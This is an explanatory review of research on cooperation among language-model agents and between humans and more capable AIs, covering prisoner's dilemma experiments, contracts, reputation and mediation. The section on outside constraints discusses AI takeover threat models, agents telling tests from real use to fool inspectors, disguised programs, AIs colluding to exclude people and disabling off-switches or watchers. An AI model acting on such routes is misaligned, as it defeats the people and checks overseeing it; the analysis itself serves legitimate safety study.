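Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models reason about this. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the translator's. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each value of X.

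When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it was mentioned, six of the nine models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

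Most of the models seem to have been calculating. In their written reasoning, they constantly mentioned their own payoff and hardly ever the total payoff. When Kundu and colleagues raised the value of a partner's cooperation to 5 or 10 units, which lowers the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10%, three of the five models they tested cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10% to 30%. But wording also affected cooperation, which it shouldn't for an agent that only calculates. Gemma 4 stopped cooperating entirely when the prompt described the agents as 10% different instead of 90% similar.

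They then told five of the models where the score came from. Of the ten sources, seven were published tests, on subjects from moral dilemmas to everyday interests such as driving a bus. The eighth was the same prisoner's dilemma. The last two were die rolls and coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so the score contained no information about either agent.

A score from a quiz about hobbies led to about as much cooperation as one from the game itself. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated almost as much when the scores came from dice and coins, as if a random match meant that the two agents thought alike. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated these random scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

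This is a serious problem for similarity as a way to bind agents. The translator's reason to cooperate is that the bookkeeper's choice is correlated with hers, and she loses that reason if the score is noise. If she cooperated, a partner like GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score, would get 3 and leave her with 0. Anyone who could fake a high score could do the same.

The models also overestimated how alike they were. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, their answers differed so often that a similarity score based on agreement led to almost no cooperation, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the same models judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62. They earned more because they believed they were more similar, and the gain lasts only as long as no agent exploits that belief.

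### Learning with the partner's learning in mind

Programs that learn by trial and error often learn to defect against each other, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", that corrects this. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings θ₁ to raise its payoff, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while holding its partner's settings θ₂ fixed. A LOLA learner raises

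V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change its partner is about to make as it learns. That change depends on θ₁, so the learner can take account of what its behaviour teaches its partner.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners always defected, while LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat without being told about it, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: an agent has to know how its partner learns, the calculations are noisy, and it looks only one step ahead. M-FOS, a 2022 method, avoids the first weakness by learning from experience how its behaviour changes its partner's over many games.

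Being able to steer a partner's learning doesn't guarantee a fair result. Suppose the translator does a proper job 75% of the time after weeks in which the bookkeeper did one, and never after weeks in which he skimped. Each proper job he does lowers his payoff by 1 that week and raises it by 1.5 on average the following week, or 1.2 when discounted at δ = 0.8, so he learns to do a proper job every week. He then averages 1.5 and she averages 2.25. If he learns and she doesn't change her strategy, his ability to adapt leaves him half a unit a week worse off than under full cooperation.

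More recent work differs on how much modelling helps. As Kundu and colleagues describe it, in Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 theory each agent models its own behaviour and its partner's together. What it expects from its partner then depends on the action it is considering, and this can sustain cooperation that is not an ordinary equilibrium. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports that agents cooperated only slightly more when they learned to predict their partners better, and that how much they valued the partner's payoff mattered far more.

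These findings are compatible. A selfish translator needs to know that the bookkeeper will work only if she does, because knowing merely that he will work gives her no reason to work herself.

### Racing to commit

A program can enforce an unfair bargain, as a contract can. Suppose the translator sends a program that works only if the bookkeeper's program works and hands over 0.8 units. If the bookkeeper reads it before choosing his own program, he should accept, since he ends with 1.2 units instead of 1.

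He could have made the same demand if he had moved first. If both make it without reading the other's program, neither gives way and each gets 1. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before understanding the other and perhaps before thinking through the consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem *commitment races* in a 2019 essay.

The ability to read a partner can be a disadvantage in such a race. A tough demand is worth making if the translator knows that the bookkeeper will study her program and adapt to it, but not if she knows that he ignores demands. The worst losses come in games where a clash is worse than no deal. In the game of chicken that Kundu and colleagues use, two drivers head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1, but if neither swerves, they get −10 each.

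Tennenholtz's game avoids the race because both sides submit their programs before either runs. Somebody then has to collect the programs and keep them sealed. Tennenholtz assumed that the programs run on a shared computer. The owner of that computer is in a similar position to the judge or mediator that mutual modelling was supposed to replace.

### Disguise

The owner of that computer also guarantees that the program each side reads is the one that runs. Otherwise, the translator could show the bookkeeper a FairBot and run a different program.

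Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each agent can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, and neither chooses its program at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents therefore defect, whatever else they can see about each other.

Partial information can still help, but it leaves room for exploitation. Duclaux and colleagues adapted DUPOC to a partner it can't fully identify. The adapted version estimates the chance that the partner is a program that would cooperate with it, and cooperates if this chance is high enough. Suppose the bookkeeper's program requires an 80% chance and estimates 90%, based on the part of the translator's program it can access. It will do the work. If the translator has sent a program that won't cooperate, she gets 3 and he gets 0.

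In their experiments, cooperation mostly rose as programs learned more about each other, though this openness can also help agents collude. Testing also has limits. If the bookkeeper tries out the translator's program on sample letters, the results bind the translator only if her program can't tell a sample from a real letter. Oesterheld's simulation meets this condition because the program receives exactly the same input both times. A language model, however, may detect that nobody needs the translation of a sample letter.

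## The view that outside constraints fail against abler agents

Sceptics think reputation, audits, courts and mutual modelling all depend on an enforcer who can roughly keep up with the agent, so none of them will constrain an agent that is far more capable than the enforcer. For example, a translator who can tell a sample letter from a real one could also fool an inspector or a judge.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that outside constraints depend on a balance of power, so they can't be relied on to control a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. His example of constraints that do work is a charitable foundation that may become more powerful than the billionaire who endowed it. Even if its directors ignore her wishes, the foundation has reason to obey the law, because a court could fine it or close it, and to pay its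 staff decently, because they could leave. But fines and lawsuits won't hold back an agent with a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take control of the world.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect that a machine much abler than people would have goals nobody intended, would achieve them better without people in the way, and would win any conflict. Such a machine would keep a bargain with people only as long as it needed them.

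The case for this view contains two separate arguments, one about deterrence and one about whom able agents choose to cooperate with. Other writers have added a third, about the people who make institutions work, and this argument doesn't depend on anyone seizing power.

### Deterrence when the agent improves

Becker's condition, g < a × f, takes for granted that an auditor who looks at a bad letter can see that it is bad, and that she can then collect the fine. If she notices with probability d and manages to collect with probability e, the condition becomes

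g < a × d × e × f.

Suppose the bookkeeper has every letter checked, the checks catch 90% of bad letters, and he can always collect the fine of 40 units. Skimping gains the translator 1 unit and loses her an average of 36 in fines. Now suppose she improves in steps, and each step doubles what she can gain by cheating and halves the chance that a check exposes her.

| Steps | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | Expected fine |
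|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 36 |
| 1 | 2 | 45% | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 22.5% | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.25% | 4.5 |

At the third step, her gain from cheating exceeds the expected fine. The bookkeeper is already checking everything, so he can't audit more. A fine of 400 would keep her honest for only two more steps, because each step divides the ratio of expected fine to gain by four.

These rates are invented, and ability may reduce some temptations. If the translator becomes able to do a proper job with 0.1 units of effort instead of 1, skimping saves her only 0.1. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on larger gains that only an able agent can reach, such as the contents of the client's bank account. It also requires that detection get worse or that the gains outgrow what the agent has to lose. If the checks kept catching 90% of her cheating, deterrence would last until the sixth step. If the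 fine also doubled at each step, deterrence would last indefinitely.

If an agent has a decisive strategic advantage, e is zero and the size of the fine doesn't matter. Bostrom described a way to shrink the temptation. If an agent's next reward gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, it has little to gain by seizing control, so even a small extra risk of losing that reward should deter it. But this means building the agent with modest wants, which changes its goals rather than constraining it from outside.

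### Whom the able cooperate with

Able agents might keep their promises to each other and still have no reason to keep them to anybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a reply on their book's website to the hope that AIs will need property rights among themselves and will therefore respect everyone's. They doubt that there will be many AIs of similar ability, since one may get ahead and control the rest. If there are several, they might merge or build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, to avoid losses from competing. If they stay separate, they could coordinate with each other without including people.

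A group of programs like FairBot, which model each other by reading each other's code, would exclude people without any hostility towards them, because a person has no code to read.

Legal scholars disagree about how much able agents would want law. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others. The abstract of a 2024 Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, argues that people benefit from rules because they forget things, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and that agents without these limits have less reason to value rules. The article's prediction seems more plausible than the lecture's argument for agents that still have to deal with people, but less plausible for agents that no longer do.

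### Cooperation that nobody buys

Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to assume that every person is a knave. The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that rules written for knaves can make people act like knaves. In December 2001 the Boston fire commissioner ended unlimited sick leave and announced that he would dock the pay of firefighters who took more than 15 days. Ten times as many called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had reported a similar result in 2000 at day-care centres in Haifa that started fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended.

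Economists call this *crowding out*. Suppose the translator would gain 1 unit by skimping, but her guilt would be as bad as losing 1.1, so she does careful work. The bookkeeper then introduces a fine of 4 and audits a tenth of her letters, which gives skimping an expected penalty of 0.4. If the fine makes sloppiness feel like something she can pay for, and her guilt falls to 0.5, her total expected loss is only 0.9, and she skimps when she would not have done so without the fine. A fine large enough to deter a purely self-interested translator would still have worked.

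Bowles doesn't think penalties always backfire. After a publicity campaign, Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, and shoppers almost stopped using them within weeks. In the commons experiment, groups that discussed and adopted their own fines did best. A penalty's effect seems to depend on whether people see it as a price, an insult or a reminder of what they already think is right.

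Institutions need some of this unrewarded cooperation. In Zhu and colleagues' game, an agent gained nothing by reporting truthfully, and in Gürerk's experiment somebody had to spend tokens to punish cheats. A court made up only of self-interested agents would have to reward every witness for honesty. Bowles's evidence concerns people, and incentives can't crowd out the conscience of an agent that never had one. But if such agents replace the clerks, witnesses and inspectors, the institution loses the people who cooperated without a reward.

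*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a related argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can withhold their money, work or obedience. But each firm and ministry has its own reasons to replace workers with AI systems, and people lose this leverage one task at a time. Firms that grow rich on AI labour can then lobby for rules that suit them, so people's loss of economic influence also weakens their political influence. None of this requires anyone to break the law or any AI system to want power.

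This argument is based on incentives and not yet on observation. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since some of their rulers need little from taxpayers and seldom listen to them. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

### Hanson's case for shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that two groups he heard from were looking at the wrong thing when they considered what sort of robots they would want in future. Most of his students wanted weak, stupid ones. A group of experts at a workshop the same week was happy to have capable robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Somebody who had to move abroad, he says, would look for a country where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not worry about theft, rather than choose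 one by its answers to a survey of values.

Hanson thinks the same applies to robots. While their abilities are close to ours, people should want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, people will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, who have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their property. If robots apply the same law to people as to each other, a modest share of a very rich economy could support people comfortably.

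In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that it is far easier for an older generation to pay a younger one to preserve specific loyalties than to prove that AI systems, and all the systems they build, will always keep certain values. He says such contracts have many successful precedents.

Hanson's argument is a good reply to the one about deterrence because it doesn't require people to catch or punish anyone. Robots of similar ability would enforce the law on each other, so the gap in ability between robots and people would matter less. The argument fails if one robot dominates the rest. A reader raises this objection in a comment below Hanson's essay, saying that a fair market will survive only if AIs are plentiful and compete with one another, so the law must prevent centralised power.

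Hanson has a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues. Pensioners' savings are safe partly because pensioners vote and have children who expect to grow old. In the later era he describes, people would own property in a society they no longer staff, defend or finance. Its members could lawfully reduce the value of that property, for instance by taxing it.

### A stake in peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AI systems capable of long-term planning should be able to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. They defend these rights as a way to protect people, whether or not AI systems have feelings. Their starting point is a game between two players, humans and AIs. For humans, attacking means shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means permanently depriving humans of power. The humans' payoff comes first:

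| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening AIs with punishment does little to deter them, because present law already lets their owners delete them, which leaves them with nothing to lose.

Merely promising not to mistreat AIs is unreliable too. Suppose humans keep control of AIs but give them part of the 5,000 units. AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer this to fighting, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving AIs alone. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions. If the total is 3,999, no division meets both, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

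Trade does better because it adds to the total. In their example, each enforceable exchange, such as computing time for a vaccine, is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have had by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, which is too optimistic. If each exchange follows the last with probability δ, trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. At δ = 0.999 that is 3,000, however many exchanges are allowed, and peace requires 5,000. δ would have to be above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, each side would have to believe the arrangement had at least an 80% chance of surviving each year. The numbers are only illustrative, and billions of exchanges at once would make peace much more attractive. But an AI system that expects to be able to do without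 people soon has a low δ, however patient it is.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If peace is worth 10,000 to each side, a player should trade unless it thinks the other is more than 83% likely to attack at the outset. This threshold falls to 50% if peace is worth only 6,000. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a signal that makes each side less afraid.

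They also point out that war destroys resources. If it destroys 20% of them and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. As long as war destroys something, some peaceful division is better for both sides, but the terms depend on the odds. If AIs were 95% likely to win, they could expect 76% from fighting, so people could keep at most 24% in a peaceful division.

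An expected shift in power can also provoke a war before the shift happens. If people and AIs are equally likely to win today, people can expect 40% of the total by fighting now. If AIs will later be 90% likely to win, people can hope to keep at most 28% by waiting. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes the total grow. In this example, the total would have to grow by more than 43% for waiting to be better.

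The proposal addresses the deterrence condition by giving an agent more to lose. This helps with agents in the middle range, which could do great damage but might lose a war. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it could win with hardly any losses and had no use for people. They also admit that rights could help a middle-range agent become that powerful by letting it accumulate resources. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, with penalties based on how much a breach helped the agent escape control.

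### What people would have to sell

AIs have a stake in peace only while people have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than most people assume, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. If Alice's hourly rate rose, she would be willing to pay Betty more.

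In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence may have cheaper options than trading with humans. He compares asking it to leave Earth its sunlight in return for human work to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault to pay $77 for a biscuit. Arnault may like biscuits, but he can buy one elsewhere for much less. Similarly, if Alice could run a program that does her taxes for a dollar, Betty couldn't charge her more than a dollar to do them.

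*On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but not that the pay will be enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this. If computer chips limit AIs, people can save them chips by doing other work. But if the limit is energy, which people also need to stay alive, AIs would do better to take the energy and do the work themselves.

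So their proposal delays the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe but doesn't stop it. Governments already protect the contracts of foreign companies, which can't vote, and Salib and Goldstein note that taxing these companies out of business would destroy the benefit of dealing with them. People without political power could be safe for the same reason, as long as others benefited from dealing with them.

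### The fear of being next

Neither Hanson nor Salib and Goldstein fully answer the worry that able agents will cooperate only with each other. Hanson assumes that robots apply one law to everyone, while Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as a single player whose attack ends all trade. But AIs that attacked people together could keep trading with each other, and would lose only their trade with humans.

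In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs might hold back from seizing people's property because each member of a coalition that did so would have to worry that it could be next. Assadi works at a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, according to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Assadi's example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it.

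The seized wealth would come to about $3,000 each if it were shared among all other Americans. Someone with $300,000 would lose on average if the seizure raised their own risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. On this arithmetic, AIs become less tempted by human property as they grow richer, which is a point in Assadi's favour.

But seizures make others fear they will be next only if they resemble the victims. Alaskans are citizens like any others, whereas people are easy to distinguish from programs. AIs that could read each other's code might even be able to verify that the seizures would stop with people.

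Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because they couldn't recover a debt from somebody in prison. Seizing one group's property thus damaged trade for others, as Assadi would predict. The inquisitors continued anyway, because they kept the assets and other people bore most of the loss.

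### Whether enforcers keep pace

Much of this dispute is about whether enforcers' abilities grow along with those of the agents they watch. Bostrom allows that law might restrain machines that hold each other in balance. Salib and Goldstein say that safety depends on people's abilities relative to those of AIs, and suggest improving defences as well as limiting AIs' power.

Those defences don't have to be perfect. In their game, with δ = 0.999, trade is worth 3,000 and an attack is worth 5,000. If people had an off switch that defeated an attack 40% of the time, leaving the attacker with nothing, the attack would also be worth 3,000, and a more reliable switch would make trade the better choice. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover, which would hurt AIs more than people. Either defence would have to be out of the AIs' reach, and the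 agents that most need deterring are the most likely to be able to reach it.

The more promising option is to have other AI agents do the watching. If the bookkeeper's checking program improved as fast as the translator did, detection could stay at 90%. Checking is also often easier than doing, as with a proof that takes years to find and an hour to verify. But people can't easily check a watcher that capable either, and the two agents might gain by colluding.

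How long the watchers can safely lag behind depends on the offence. If the bookkeeper's program takes a month to catch up with a new way of cheating, he receives about four bad letters and can fine the translator afterwards. But if she can use that month to take over the court, nobody will be able to fine her afterwards. Reputation, audits and courts all punish after the fact, so the watchers would have to be ahead from the start against an agent that could disable them.

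## How present AI agents behave under each constraint

An agent can undermine cooperation without outwitting its enforcers if it fails to see that cooperating would serve it better, or doubts that the other agents have seen this. The folk theorem and related results show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Researchers can already test whether LLM agents find it.

### Cooperation without a constraint

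Early language models cooperated more than self-interest requires. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds and cooperated at least as much as people typically do. In another study, GPT-4 was much less forgiving and stopped cooperating for good after a single defection, which amounts to playing grim trigger.

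Much of this kindness disappeared in some *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same families. Each model played 100 separate one-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time, and its reasoning model o1 cooperated 16% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time without reasoning and 3% with it. In a similar game for four players, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning.

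Reasoning alone can't explain why some models cooperate less than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 96% of the time even with extended thinking on, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, cooperated only 3% of the time.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 agents into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned about five times as much as groups of o1 agents. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, and the GPT-4o agents gradually cooperated less. In groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50%.

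In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation, adapting an experiment in which Gürerk and his co-authors had people choose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each could give up to 20 tokens per round, and rewards and punishments had the same prices as in the original experiment. The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it gave five tokens or fewer.

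| | Average gift | Free riders | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, almost exactly the 40 that each agent gets if nobody gives anything. But the paper's title is too sweeping, because o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort mostly gave about ten tokens whatever the others did, which is neither generous nor free riding. The researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview.

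The last column of the table matters most for the institutional view. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but the GPT-4o agents almost never punished. A GPT-4o agent that stopped giving would have saved about 10.6 tokens a round, and since punishment was so rare, only a loss of rewards could have deterred it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence. The agents probably cooperated, and chose the community with sanctions, because they were inclined to cooperate.

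Neither experiment gave the agents a goal, and Li and Shirado didn't tell theirs that the game would repeat. An agent that defects in a single round may have reasoned correctly about its own payoff. The results therefore provide little evidence about how self-interested agents respond to constraints, but they do show that a partner can't rely on an ordinary model's kindness.

### What the theorem requires

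Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test whether agents told to maximise their own points will cooperate when only the rules give them a reason to. In a single round with no added rules, the newer models, both reasoning and non-reasoning, defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It cooperated 95% of the time when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, so the instruction to maximise points probably accounts for part of the difference.

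The experiment compares four *mechanisms*, meaning changes to the rules that leave the agents' goals alone: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues first prove that all four can work. Take any game with an equilibrium, such as mutual skimping, and another outcome that every agent strictly prefers. Each mechanism then has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the agents get the payoffs of the better outcome, under these conditions:

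- Repetition requires a high enough δ.
- Reputation also requires a high enough δ. Agents must be able to see the whole history of their partner, of their partner's past partners, and so on, because the proof uses the standing rule and they need to tell a just refusal from a cheat.
- Mediation works even in a single meeting, if the mediator's policy is like the one for the two traders.
- Contracts also work in a single meeting, if every agent accepts and the payments are large enough to make the agreed action best whatever the others do.

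In the main experiments, though, agents saw only the last three rounds. For short histories like this, and for reputations that leave out the partner's partners, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that agents would want to carry out the punishment once somebody had cheated.

Three rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating if agents carry them out. With the translator's payoffs and δ = 0.8, she gains 1 unit now by cheating and loses about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) over three rounds of punishment. With a single round she would lose only 0.8, so she would cheat.

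### Four mechanisms in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested agents running on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they count as two. They ran every match-up three times, except in the reputation tests, where partners change. In total, they collected more than 50,000 decisions.

One of the four dilemmas was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three agents each keep 1 unit or put it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who then shares the proceeds or keeps them.

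In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, both earn it. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, either could earn 6 instead of 5 by dropping to 4. They have the same reason to go from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2, where each earns only 2.

For repetition and reputation, the researchers told agents that another round would follow with probability 0.8. They actually ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, which avoids the noise of stopping at random. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on the proposals before playing under the chosen one.

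The scores below run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average that Tewolde and colleagues report. The other columns show the points they report for each game, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
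| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, simpler histories | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

The results varied by game. Contracts beat mediation on average mainly because of the public goods game, and repetition did better than either in the trust game. Reputation achieved two thirds of the possible gain in the trust game with simpler histories, but was no better than having no mechanism in the traveller's dilemma.

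Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one agent to propose a good one. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Once a contract had won the vote, nearly every agent signed it. Mediators depended more on the agents' choices at the final step, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even to a sound mediator.

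Contracts also moved points from some agents to others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 over the four games under contracts, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everybody had kept their money. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here. Claude's figure is very uncertain because each match-up was run three times, but it illustrates that a contract can raise the total and still leave one party worse off if that party doesn't read it carefully.

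### Why reputation lagged

Agents in the reputation runs saw codes for a partner's past actions, such as A0 or A1, and the points each side had received, but nobody told them which actions deserved blame. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the lack of a shared norm for reading these histories made reputation less effective. A contract states the penalty for defecting, whereas an agent reading a history must work out what the partner is like, what it will do next and how to respond. Agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their written reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

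Agents did worse with the fuller histories, even though these contain the information the standing rule needs. The image-scoring experiments with students might have suggested this result. The fuller histories also gave agents more to work through. With a three-round window, a simple record of a partner in a two-player game has three entries. The fuller record has seven, because it also includes earlier rounds played by the partner's opponents and by those opponents' own opponents.

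Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain if reputation was working at all. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. Timing may explain part of this, since only the first round has partners without a history and cooperation could have declined afterwards. When Tewolde and colleagues varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler version of reputation scored 0.54 at δ = 0.7, 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. The game is likely to last longer at a higher δ, which gives a calculating agent more to lose from a bad reputation, so the scores should not have fallen. The runs were small, and some of the decline may be due to chance.

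Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found a similar effect of long histories in games with a fixed partner. Seven models played copies of themselves in four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less as they saw more of the past. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds and 21% of the time when it saw 80.

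When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, much of the cooperation returned. So the main problem was the history's content rather than its length. Old defections stayed in view and kept provoking new ones, whereas a person might have forgotten them. Cooperation often declined less when the agents answered without reasoning first.

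This makes it more believable that longer records can do harm, but it doesn't explain CoopEval's results. Cooperation in Liu and colleagues' games usually peaked when agents saw five rounds or fewer, and CoopEval's agents never saw more than four. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the second isn't fully independent support.

Reputation scored low in CoopEval, but it raised cooperation much further in RepuNet and in the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where agents described each other's conduct in words. Readers can learn from a message criticising a donor how to judge what happened, which they can't do from CoopEval's codes. This fits Tewolde's caveat that CoopEval compares particular implementations and can't rank whole families of mechanisms. A reputation system with an agreed norm might do much better, and mediation might do worse without the vote.

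### What happens when better agents spread

The averages above come from a population in which every model is equally common. Outside an experiment, people would probably drop a model that kept losing money and copy one that made it. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more become more common. In their version, each step works as follows:

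new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff),

after which the shares are scaled to add up to 1. The payoff is what a model earns on average against the current population. A steady lead of 0.1 points adds only about 1% per step to one model's share relative to another's, but over the 1,000 steps they ran it multiplies that ratio by about 22,000.

Only the mix of models changes in this simulation; the models don't learn. Whether that change favours cooperation depends on the rules. Suppose half the traders cooperate, half cheat, and each pair meets once. Cooperators score 1 on average and cheats score 2, so cheats replace the cooperators.

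Now suppose they meet repeatedly at δ = 0.8 and the cooperators play grim trigger. A cooperator averages 2 per round with another cooperator and 0.8 with a cheat, while a cheat averages 1.4 with a cooperator and 1 with another cheat. In an evenly mixed population, cooperators earn 1.4 and cheats 1.2, so cooperation spreads.

CoopEval's results followed this pattern. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out of the population because it occasionally cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition the score rose from 0.587 to 0.992, with mediation from 0.695 to 1.000, and with contracts from 0.801 to 0.999. Repetition is the most impressive of the three because it needs no third party to enforce a bargain.

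No such figure exists for reputation, because the simulation requires a table of what each model earns against each of the others. Tewolde and colleagues say they can't sensibly build one when partners change every round. This is a large gap, since reputation is the mechanism with the most room to improve.

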